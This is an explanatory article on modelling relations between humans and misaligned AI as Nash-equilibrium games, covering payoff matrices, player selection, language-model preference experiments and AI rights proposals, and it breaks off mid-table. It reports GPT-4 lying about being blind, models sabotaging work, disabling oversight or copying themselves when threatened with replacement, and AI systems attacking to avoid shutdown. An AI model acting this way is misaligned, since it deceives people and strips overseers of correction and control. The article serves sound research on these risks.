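# Nash equilibrium as a model of relations between humans and advanced AI systems

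## What a Nash equilibrium is, and what it would mean for one to describe humans and AI

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant would gain by changing only their own strategy. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each person's choice depends on what others choose. John Nash published it in 1950, as a graduate student at Princeton, and shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics for it with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Economists have since used the idea to study auctions and competition between firms, political scientists to study voting and arms control, and biologists to study conflict between animals.

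Since about 2024, some legal scholars, philosophers and policy analysts have applied Nash equilibrium to relations between humans and misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that reliably act toward goals their developers or users do not want. Some conclude that the two sides will fight, others that they will trade or deter each other. Each conclusion depends on the author's choice of game and on some reason to think the players would reach its equilibrium.

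### Games, strategies and the definition

In game theory, a game is a model that lists the players, what each can do, what each knows, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers. It can reflect anything the player cares about, including money, survival and the welfare of others, so players need not be selfish.

A pure strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where it might have to act. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure strategies. A tax inspector who audits at random uses a mixed strategy, and so does a poker player who sometimes bluffs. Players compare mixed strategies by their probability-weighted average payoffs, so the payoffs have to show how much better one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank.

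A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. If one strategy is best whatever the others do, it is a dominant strategy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called a combination of strategies an equilibrium point if it is "self-countering", meaning that each player's strategy in it is a best response to the rest. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the condition in a form that is easy to write out. Let s stand for a combination of strategies, pᵢ(s) for player i's payoff from it, and (s; rᵢ) for the same combination after player i alone has switched to some other strategy rᵢ. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every possible rᵢ,

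pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ).

Both papers contain a proof that every finite game, one with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies each, has at least one equilibrium. The result depends on allowing mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If both players toss fair coins, each has an expected score of zero and neither can raise it by changing only their own strategy.

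The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but a game may have several, an equilibrium may be bad for every player, and its existence is no evidence that real players will find it.

### Finding equilibria in three small games

In the examples below, two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time between restraint and attack. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. A cell is an equilibrium in pure strategies if neither player would get a higher payoff by switching while the other's choice stays fixed.

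Here is a prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*:

| | Column restrains itself | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains itself** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since Row could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by attacking. The two cells with a lone attacker are not equilibria either, because the player under attack gets 0 and could get 1 by attacking too. If both attack, either player who alone switched to restraint would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual restraint. Attack is also dominant, because it yields 3 rather than 2 against a restrained opponent and 1 rather than 0 against an attacker.

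The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines a prisoner's dilemma as any game with T > R > P > S. R is the reward each player gets when both show restraint, and P is the punishment each gets when both attack. When only one attacks, the attacker gets the temptation payoff T and the other player gets the "sucker" payoff S.

Swapping the top two payoffs produces an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone:

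| | Column restrains itself | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, because a player who attacked alone would see their payoff fall from 3 to 2. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a player who stopped alone would see their payoff fall from 1 to 0. The general condition is that R is the highest payoff and S the lowest, with T and P between them in either order.

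Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players will reach the problem of equilibrium selection, and the ordering of the payoffs does not answer it. Suppose Row thinks Column will restrain itself with probability q. Restraint then brings Row 3q on average, while attack brings 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above one half. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting alone for the stag 0. That is also an assurance game, but a hunter needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the partner will go after the stag for the stag to be the better choice.

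Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Compared with the prisoner's dilemma, the bottom two payoffs have changed places:

| | Column restrains itself | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains itself** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row attacks** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here T > R > S > P. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by attacking. Mutual attack is not one either, because either player could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by yielding. The equilibria in pure strategies are the two cells in which one side attacks and the other yields, and the players disagree about which is better. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player attacks with probability one half. Each then expects 1.5 from either choice, so neither has a reason to change, but mutual attack, which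 both rank last, still occurs with probability one quarter.

In any symmetric game of this shape, two comparisons determine which pure equilibria exist. Comparing T with R gives the best response to restraint, and comparing P with S gives the best response to attack. To claim that humans and an AI system are in a prisoner's dilemma is to claim that attack is the best response in both cases. If attack is the best response only to attack, the game may be an assurance game, and mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

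The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently. If Row has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and Column has those of the assurance game, Row will attack whatever Column does. Column would restrain itself if Row did, but if it knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row acts on them, it will attack too. Mutual attack is again the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both than mutual restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this case as a common knowledge version of the dilemma. So the bad result follows even if only one side has a dominant reason to attack, provided the other side knows about it.

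Each of these checks compared two payoffs of the same player, never one player's payoff with the other's. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by 100 would therefore leave every equilibrium unchanged, including the mixed ones. This removes one worry about applying the concept to humans and AI, because it doesn't require a common scale for human welfare and whatever an AI system pursues. A larger worry is whether the AI system has stable payoffs at all.

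When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an empty threat, one that the player making it would not want to carry out if the time came. Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfection, requires every threat to be worth carrying out. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that is itself a game, including parts that play never reaches.

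### The Nash bargaining solution is something else

Nash also proposed a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement, which people confuse with Nash equilibrium because both bear his name. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held in Stockholm for the 1994 Nobel prize, lists the four requirements behind the rule. Rescaling a player's payoffs should not change the result. The players should not pass over a deal that both prefer. Removing options that nobody would have chosen should make no difference. Players in identical positions should get the same. The only rule that meets all four is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what each would get if bargaining failed, known as the disagreement point.

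Suppose two sides can share 10 units, and a breakdown would leave one side with 4 and the other with nothing. If the first side's share is x, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes (x − 4)(10 − x), which gives a split of 7 to 3. The same problem can also be modeled as a game in which both sides write down a demand at the same time and get what they demanded if the total is no more than 10. The splits 7 to 3, 5 to 5 and 9 to 1 are all Nash equilibria of this game, because a side that asked for more would cause a breakdown and a side that asked for less would get less. The equilibrium concept alone therefore doesn't single out the 7 to 3 split that the bargaining solution selects.

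The bargaining solution also assumes that players can bind themselves to an agreement, whereas Nash equilibrium assumes they cannot. Nash connected the two by showing that if players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, the equilibria of the demand game approach the bargaining solution as that uncertainty shrinks.

### Three reasons to expect equilibrium play

The definition by itself gives no reason to think that anyone will play an equilibrium. The literature offers three, and they suit different situations.

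Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe how an equilibrium can work as an explicit or tacit agreement that needs no court or police, because each party does best by keeping it as long as the others do. A promise of mutual restraint is self-enforcing in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. This reasoning assumes that the players can reach an agreement and that each then expects the others to keep it.

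Another reason is that players might work out the equilibrium themselves. In his doctoral thesis, Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational play would look like. He required that the prediction be unique, that the players be able to deduce it, and that knowing it give none of them a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium can meet these requirements. The argument applies to a game that players meet once, which makes it attractive for thinking about a single decisive conflict, but Nash himself called it "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The players must know the whole game and, under conditions that a later section sets out, a good deal about each other. Uniqueness is also a demanding requirement. Assurance games and chicken have several equilibria, so the argument must be supplemented with a theory of which one players will select. The prisoner's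 dilemma requires less knowledge, since a player with a dominant strategy needs to know only its own payoffs.

The thesis also contains what Nash called the "mass action" interpretation, which, as Kuhn and colleagues note, he never published elsewhere. It doesn't require anyone to understand the game or reason about it. Nash imagined a large population of participants for each position in the game, with members drawn at random to play repeatedly. Participants learn from experience how well each pure strategy does and come to use only those that do best. If the frequencies of the strategies settle down, they form an equilibrium. A mixed strategy then describes the make-up of a population. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, for example, half of the members could always attack and half always yield. Biologists independently arrived at a similar picture, with natural selection in place of experience.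 Whether learning or selection settles down depends on the process, and in some known cases it settles on something other than an equilibrium.

Whether a Nash equilibrium can describe humans and AI therefore depends on which of the three justifications is used. The self-enforcing agreement requires that people and an AI system could settle on terms and expect each other to keep them. The argument from reasoning requires evidence that both sides understand the game they are in. Mass action requires many similar encounters with feedback, which everyday dealings between millions of users and many copies of an AI system might supply. A first attempt by an AI system to take control of a country could not, because neither side would have a record of earlier attempts to learn from. Defending equilibrium analysis on one of these grounds does not defend it on the others. For example, laboratory evidence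 that AI systems converge on equilibrium after a thousand rounds of a game would reveal rather little about a conflict that happens once.

### Describing behaviour and recommending it

The same equilibrium can be used as a forecast or as advice, and it may suit one use but not the other. It has a clear merit as advice to all the players at once because, as Holt and Roth point out, if such advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it. But someone who advises only the human side wants the best response to what the AI system will do. If the AI system will not play its part of an equilibrium, the human part may be poor advice.

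From the beginning, people have not always played as the Nash equilibrium predicts. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not stick to mutual attack, which is the equilibrium. Holt and Roth mention many later experiments in which players managed some cooperation, but they still think the equilibrium is informative because it shows where cooperation will be hard to sustain.

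The concept of Nash equilibrium can also help people redesign a game. American hospitals once competed for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier, eventually more than a year before graduation. The solution was a central clearinghouse whose rules make it an equilibrium for hospitals and applicants to take part. Anyone who concludes that humans and AI systems are headed for mutual attack will probably want a similar redesign, one that changes the rules or payoffs so that restraint is a best response.

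## Deciding who the players are and whether an AI system has payoffs

Row and Column were only labels, but in a game about humans and AI we have to specify who is choosing, because a player must prefer some outcomes to others and be able to carry out a strategy. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article arguing that humans and advanced AI systems are likely to end up in conflict under current law, uses a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". "Humans" covers billions of people with different interests, and "AIs" may cover many players, one, or none.

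### When an AI system is a tool

A bank's trading program can ruin a rival bank, but an economist modelling the two banks would not list the program as a third player. The program has no ranking of outcomes apart from its owner's, so the player is the bank that uses it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the same rule to advanced AI. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the players are the people who control it and the rest of humanity, and the outcome depends on how much the first group cares about the second. Mohseni adds that this case requires the AI to be perfectly aligned with at least some group of people.

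An AI system is worth listing as a separate player if it reliably acts on a ranking of outcomes that differs from its owner's and has at least one move that the owner cannot rule out. A system with different goals but no such move can be treated as a defective product, and one with many moves but no goals of its own as a tool of its owner. The same system can be a player in one game and not in another. For example, a coding assistant might be a tool in a game between two software firms but a player in a game about whether its developer can supervise it.

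Being a player in a game requires much less than being a person. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, discuss a proposal that an AI system must have agency, a theory of mind and self-awareness to count as a person. They add further conditions for what they call a subject, including inner continuity and authority about its own mental states. A player needs none of these further conditions. Firms and states are players in standard models, and biologists use the same mathematics for animals that presumably don't reflect on themselves.

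### Three requirements for a dangerous player

Salib and Goldstein use a stricter test because they want to identify AI systems capable of serious conflict with humans. Such a system must have goals that conflict with human goals, reason strategically, and have at least moderate power.

By goals they mean only that a system's actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. They expect goals to diverge because developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour and cannot write a goal in directly. In one well-known case, developers rewarded an AI system in a boat-racing game for hitting balloons along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same balloons instead of finishing the race. Differing goals lead to conflict partly because both sides need resources. Differing goals also give the owner a reason to replace the system. If the system's goals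 overlap with the owner's by 40 percent, a successor with 80 percent overlap is worth much more to the owner, but the original system cannot achieve its goals once it has been shut down.

Salib and Goldstein point out that conflict could also arise without misalignment, if two hostile groups of people each had an AI system aligned with that group's interests. By the test above, though, the players in that game are the two groups.

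Strategic reasoning means anticipating what others will decide and planning around it. Without it, a misaligned system would not foresee that its owner might turn it off, and the owner could probably do so without trouble. Salib and Goldstein cite a safety test of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as one sign that the ability is emerging. The model hired a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots and claimed to be blind when the worker asked why it needed help. Nash's mass-action interpretation does not require strategic reasoning, but Salib and Goldstein need it because they are describing a decisive conflict that the two sides have had no chance to learn from.

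The power requirement sorts AI systems into three tranches:

| Tranche | Definition | Why it is in or out of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | Humans can reliably control the system, however much its goals conflict with theirs | Nothing it does can hurt humans much. Salib and Goldstein put GPT-4 here, since its operator could turn it off instantly |
| Moderate power | Roughly human-level abilities, with wide margins in both directions | It has some chance of escaping control, but all-out conflict could also go badly for it |
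| High power | The system could reliably overpower humanity | It may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them |

In the low and high tranches, one side's choice makes little difference to the other side's payoff, so there is little strategic interaction to analyse. Salib and Goldstein are also looking for legal changes that would alter behaviour, and they think law could do little about a system in the high tranche. They expect moderate-power systems to dominate in the short and medium term.

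This restriction is reasonable, but it limits the conclusions a good deal. A system's tranche depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities, since the same model is easier to control on one closely watched server than as thousands of copies with internet access. Mohseni also assumes that as AI systems become more capable, they will depend less on humans, and the harm humans can threaten will shrink relative to what the systems can produce. If this is right, the middle tranche may be short-lived, and results about moderate-power systems apply to a transitional period. Mohseni gives reasons for the assumption but does not derive it from the model.

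### Whether "humans" can be one player

Models of war often treat a whole state as a single player, and Salib and Goldstein follow that practice. They also have a reason specific to AI, which is that the law in effect coordinates millions of people around an owner's decision. Under current law an AI system is its owner's property, and if the owner wanted to shut it down, courts, police and if necessary the armed forces would by default back the owner.

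Salib and Goldstein's own account of the owner's incentives counts against the simplification. The company gets most of the benefit from shutting down a misaligned system, while the risk of retaliation extends to anyone who might side with the company, possibly all of humanity. People may also not all side with the company. Salib and Goldstein mention that a misaligned system might try to move to one of its owner's competitors in exchange for resources or some freedom, which would require a human partner.

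Much can depend on who counts as a player. Suppose a company would gain 3 by shutting down an AI system and installing a more obedient one. The system retaliates if anyone tries to shut it down and otherwise leaves people alone. Retaliation causes an expected harm of 1 to the company and 9 to everyone else. If humans are a single player, their payoff is 3 − 1 − 9 = −7 from shutting the system down and 0 from leaving it running. Peace is then a Nash equilibrium, provided that the AI system also prefers peace to attacking first.

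If the company is a player in its own right, shutdown brings it 3 − 1 = 2, so it goes ahead, and the peaceful equilibrium disappears. The technology and the total harm haven't changed. Peace becomes an equilibrium again if the company has to bear more than 3 of the 10, for instance because a court would make it compensate the victims.

Splitting the human side into separate players weakens Salib and Goldstein's prediction of conflict less than it weakens their hopes for peace. In the one-shot game described in the next section, attacking is already the dominant strategy for humanity as a single player, and a company that bears only part of the risk has even more reason to attack. But a peaceful equilibrium requires whoever controls the off switch to value peace about as much as humanity as a whole does.

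Human bargaining power can disappear in a similar way. Mohseni considers an AI system that depends on some input, such as labour or chips, which it can buy from any of several identical human groups. The groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would get if bargaining failed, however badly the AI system needs the input. If all humans were modelled as a single player, that player would hold out for more. If one group controls the input alone, it keeps its leverage, but the rest of humanity does not automatically share in it.

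### Whether copies of an AI system are one player

Salib and Goldstein leave open, in a footnote, how to count AI systems. They suggest that the first AI system of the kind they describe may be a single actor even if it runs as millions of copies, provided the copies have identical goals and can coordinate. They add that this first system might crowd out investment in others like it, in which case treating "AIs" as one player may not be a simplification.

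Copies of an AI system with "identical goals" share payoffs only if they rank outcomes in the same way, as they do when they all want a certain disease cured. If each copy wants to keep itself running, their goals are worded identically, but their interests are opposed whenever there is hardware for only one of them.

Shared payoffs are not enough without coordination. Suppose two copies both get 3 if both attack, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. A single player in control of both would attack. If they are separate players, there is a second equilibrium in which both wait, because either copy would lower its payoff from 1 to 0 by attacking alone. Developers who can stop copies from communicating may therefore change what happens without changing any copy's goals. (A later section deals with copies that coordinate by reasoning about each other.)

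Splitting a side into separate players removed an equilibrium in the company's case and added one here. Splitting can add equilibria because Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, while a merged player can change several moves at once. It can also remove pure-strategy equilibria, but only if the members of the side have different payoffs.

Watching what copies of an AI system do may not show whether they are one player. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 copies joined an attack. They might have coordinated, or they might have made the same choice separately because they had the same inclinations. The other 400 might have had different goals, but they might also have stayed out because they had other tasks or didn't know about the attack.

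Copies can also come to differ as developers and users modify them. Mohseni models this by assuming that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a tenth of their resources to humans, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction f of its resources. Misaligned variants then spread whenever q × f is less than one tenth, because they lose a smaller share to monitoring, on average, than aligned variants leave to humans.

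If the monitors come from the AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. If q × f starts at 0.2, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.2, or one half. Misaligned variants die out if they start below that share of the population and take over if they start above it. These population dynamics are close to Nash's mass-action picture, and a game with a single AI player whose goals never change can't represent them.

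### What it means for an AI system to have payoffs

We can assign payoffs to an AI system without settling whether it wants anything. Economists have long treated a person's preferences as a summary of their choices, an approach called revealed preference. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance allows us to describe a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour. Mohseni relies on both approaches and makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems. The model assumes only that these systems act as if they pursue goals, and that the goals can differ from what their developers intended.

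This answer avoids a metaphysical question, but whether it works for a given AI system is an empirical question that depends on how orderly the system's choices are. If a system picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no assignment of numbers fits its choices. If its choices change with the wording of a question, each wording may need a different set of payoffs. In games with mixed strategies, the payoffs must also represent how the system trades off probabilities. Researchers have used several methods to test how orderly language models' choices are.

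### Experiments on whether language models' choices are coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had them choose the one they preferred. They presented the options in both orders and recorded how often each one won. Then they fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that a language model will choose x over y with probability

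P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal average utility each win half the time, and the larger the gap, the more predictable the choice.

The fit improved with the size of the language model. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one above. The value larger models placed on a lottery also came closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes, the property mixed strategies require. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

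Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question how much a good fit shows. In *Incoherent Values?*, they argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned each of 100 statements from the earlier study into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A ladder passes against an alternative if its win rate never falls as the version improves.

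GPT-5.4, the full-sized model in an OpenAI family, passed in 41.3 percent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The medium-sized version did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 percent, and the smallest scored 25.3 and 58.2 percent. Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, but larger models did not reliably do better, contrary to the earlier finding that coherence grows with scale.

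A model fails the test if its win rate dips even slightly anywhere on the ladder. A model that never chooses any version of the statement still passes, because its win rate is flat. A second language model wrote the ladders and a third checked their order, with some human review, so a model whose actual preferences ordered the versions differently would also look incoherent.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise what is probably the more serious problem for game theory. They fitted utilities for seven language models over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.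 If the fitted utilities worked as payoffs, a model should have written better when winning would fund an outcome it ranked highly.

The models did not write measurably better for a high-utility prize. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, judges who could not see the prize favoured the text with the high-utility prize 51.2 percent of the time, excluding ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since urging them to try hard raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Prizes did sometimes affect the writing. When the prize was something generically harmful, the text won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with a text written for no specified prize.

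The fitted utilities did not predict what the models would do, perhaps because the models did not believe in the sponsor or because training had taught them to write equally well for any acceptable cause. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which measured preferences did predict models' donation advice and refusals, though not reliably their performance on tasks.

A separate difficulty is that a language model acting for a person has to estimate that person's payoffs. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models written descriptions of a user and asked for dollar values in two ways. If a model says the user would pay up to $500 for one flight and $420 for another, and both cost $300, it should also say that the second would have to become $80 cheaper to be equally attractive. They tested nine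 combinations of user description and product type. For five models, no single set of dollar values fitted the answers in any of the nine combinations, and for the sixth, none fitted in four. The two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The study had no human comparison, and people also answer such questions inconsistently. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, the results are not evidence about any payoffs of their own.

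How much of this matters depends on the game. Finding the pure equilibria of the small games in the previous section requires knowing only which outcome the AI system prefers in each of two comparisons. The outcomes are often very different, such as running freely and being deleted, and current models seem to make such coarse choices fairly consistently. Mixed equilibria and thresholds such as "restrain yourself if the other side will do so with probability above one half" require finer measurements, which the ladder results give some reason to distrust.

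The competition experiment suggests that a system may not act on its ranking of outcomes even when its questionnaire answers are consistent. Behaviour in the situation of interest is therefore stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models that were told they would be replaced by systems with different goals introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Researchers staged these situations, and the results do not provide a full set of payoffs, but they are direct evidence of how such a system ranks being replaced.

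### A checklist for choosing players

1. List the decisions that matter, such as switching a system off or giving it internet access, and name who can make each one.
2. For each AI system, ask whether it reliably acts against its owner's wishes and has some move the owner cannot prevent. If not, list the owner instead.
3. Treat several actors as one player only if they rank the relevant outcomes in the same way and have some means of acting together.
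4. For copies of an AI system, say what they share (goals, instructions, a channel of communication) and whether they will still share it at the end of the period the game covers.
5. Take an AI system's payoffs from choices in situations like the one in the game, and check that they survive a change of wording.
6. Check that each side can affect the other's payoff. If it can't, the game is probably the wrong tool.

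Some signs that an author has chosen badly are visible in the finished model:

- An equilibrium vanishes, or a new one appears, when one side is split in two. The result then rests on the unity of that side, which needs its own defence.
- A player has a move that no actual person or organisation could make. Salib and Goldstein cite an analysis by RAND, a research institute, on which stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide. "Humans" can do that in a matrix, but no government could order it alone.
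- Two players have payoffs that always rise and fall together, which usually means that one of them is the other's tool.
- The AI player combines preferences measured in today's chatbots with the powers of a hypothetical future system, so that its payoffs and its strategies describe two different things.

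## Writing a one-shot game of conflict and finding its equilibria

After choosing the players, a modeller sets out the moves available to each and the payoff each gets from every combination of moves. Salib and Goldstein give humans and AI systems the same two moves, "attack" and "ignore". Besides violence, attacks by humans include shutting an AI system down, retraining it or keeping it under total control, because each of these would stop the system from pursuing its own goals. Attacks by an AI system include anything that might stop humans from pursuing their goals. Ignoring the other side means leaving it alone, which is labelled "restraint" in the tables below.

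Under these definitions, a company that retrains a misaligned model is attacking it, even though companies routinely replace faulty software. Mutual restraint would be unusual, because it would require the owner to let a misaligned system keep using expensive computers for goals the owner does not share.

Salib and Goldstein deliberately leave out limited attacks. An AI system that killed one executive to avoid being shut down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and humans who disabled an AI system only temporarily could expect it to strike back. So a side that attacks has reason to aim for permanent victory. They concede that this reasoning is weaker if neither side could credibly threaten a devastating counterattack.

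### The state of nature

Salib and Goldstein call the present legal position of AI systems, which have neither rights nor duties, a "state of nature". They model it as follows, with the AI system's payoff first and the humans' second:

| | Humans attack | Humans restrain themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI restrains itself** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans restrain themselves, attacking gives the AI system a payoff of 5000 instead of 3000. If humans attack, attacking gives it 1000 instead of 0. The game is symmetric, so humans face the same comparisons. Attacking is dominant for both, and mutual attack is the only equilibrium, though it gives each side a third of the payoff from mutual restraint.

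Four assumptions lie behind the numbers:

| Assumption | How it appears in the payoffs |
|---|---|
| Attacking can pay, because a victor can use resources that the loser would have consumed | A lone attacker gets 5000, compared with 3000 in peace |
| Attacks have costs, including weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack | The two payoffs add up to 5000 after a lone attack, compared with 6000 in peace |
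| Offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to be attacked and have to defend | Attacking an attacker brings 1000, and failing to do so brings 0 |
| Mutual attack destroys more than a lone attack | The payoffs add up to only 2000 |

The first and third assumptions produce the equilibrium. The other two make it wasteful.

Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the numbers matters, not their exact values. That is right for this game, but the verbal assumptions don't fully determine the relationship. Suppose the 6000 available in peace is all there is to divide. A lone attack worth 5000 then destroys a sixth of it on average and gives the attacker the rest. Attacking a restrained opponent leaves the attacker better off than peace only if the attack destroys less than half. Attacks could destroy resources and victors could gain them, as assumed, even if the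 losses came to more than half. In a conflict that might involve engineered viruses or attacks on power grids, it isn't obvious that the losses would stay below that level.

### Protecting AI systems from deletion

The law usually deals with violence by punishing it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment would not deter an AI system in the state of nature, since it already expects humans to destroy it if they can and has nothing more to lose.

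They then consider basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals without consent. The owner could still make the system work for the owner all day. The humans' hostile move is now to exploit the AI system, and the AI system can attack or obey:

| | Humans exploit | Humans restrain themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

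Only the lower left cell differs from the first game, because the rights have moved 1500 from humans to the AI system. Exploitation is still dominant for humans, because it brings 1000 rather than 0 against an attacking system and 3500 rather than 3000 against an obedient one. The AI system's best response to exploitation is now to obey, which brings it 1500 rather than 1000. Exploit and obey is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is better for both sides than mutual attack.

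Salib and Goldstein point out that this is an odd kind of safety, because if humans became kinder and left the AI system alone, its best response would be to attack, for a payoff of 5000 instead of 3000.

Salib and Goldstein reject this solution partly because it depends on the exact payoffs. The transfer must exceed 1000, or the AI system will not obey. It must also leave humans with more than 3000, or they will not want to exploit. When a lone attack is worth 5000, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 meets both conditions. They then replace 5000 with 3999 throughout. The state of nature is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a transfer above 1000 leaves humans with less than 2999, so no transfer meets both conditions. In general, the scheme works only if a lone attack is worth more than 4000, the sum of one side's payoffs from peace and from war.

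Salib and Goldstein conclude that with a payoff of 3999 the rights "absolutely cannot work to generate a safe equilibrium". This is true of pure strategies, but the game still has a mixed equilibrium. With a transfer of 1001, each side's best response depends on what the other does, much as in matching pennies. In the only equilibrium, the AI system attacks with probability 0.2 percent and humans exploit with probability 99.9 percent, which is almost the same outcome as before. If a lone attack is worth 3500, the smallest transfers that work leave the AI system attacking about a third of the time. The benefit of the rights therefore fades more gradually as the payoffs change than the pure strategies suggest, although a mixed strategy is hard to interpret in a conflict that happens once.

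The test also assumes that every unit the AI system gains takes exactly one unit from humans. Nash equilibrium gives no basis for this, since rescaling either side's payoffs doesn't change the equilibria. The assumption makes sense if both sides are dividing a common resource such as computing time. A right not to be deleted may work differently, because storing a retired model probably costs its owner little and might be worth a lot to the model. If each unit the AI system gained took only half a unit from humans, transfers between 1000 and 1998 would work even with 3999.

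Their other objection, about credibility, seems stronger to me than the numerical one, and it survives both of these points.

These rights benefit the AI system only by taking something from humans, so humans would always have a reason to withdraw them later. An AI system that expected this would again face the state-of-nature game, where its dominant strategy is to attack. Salib and Goldstein instead propose contract rights, which are meant to avoid this problem by making repeated trade possible and peace therefore more valuable to both sides. The next section examines their proposal.

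### When a lone attack can fail

Salib and Goldstein's payoff of 5000 already accounts for the risk of a counterattack, so it is an average over good and bad outcomes. To see how much that risk matters, we can instead treat 5000 as the payoff from a successful lone attack. Let q be the probability of success, and suppose that failure leaves the attacker with 0.

A lone attack is then worth 5000q on average, compared with 3000 for restraint. Attacking a restrained opponent is the better choice only if q is above 0.6. Suppose the victim gets 0 whether or not the attack succeeds, perhaps because a failed attack ruins both sides. Attack is still the best response to attack, since 1000 is more than 0. When q is below 0.6, the game is therefore an assurance game.

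The peaceful equilibrium can still be hard to reach. Each side should restrain itself only if it thinks the other will do so with probability above

1000 / (4000 − 5000q).

The required confidence is about 95 percent at q = 0.59, 67 percent at q = 0.5, and 40 percent at q = 0.3. Making attacks slightly less reliable is enough to create a peaceful equilibrium, but attacks have to become much less reliable before two wary players would choose it.

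The assumption that a failed attack ruins its victim is a strong one. If an attempted takeover fails, humans might keep most of what they had. An AI system might likewise survive a failed shutdown because it has copies elsewhere. Let the victim of a failed attack keep v, so that restraint in the face of an attack is worth (1 − q)v on average. With mutual attack still worth 1000 to each side, the type of game depends on both numbers:

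| Victim keeps (v) | Prisoner's dilemma | Intermediate range | Restraint is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q above 0.6 | Assurance game below 0.6 | Never |
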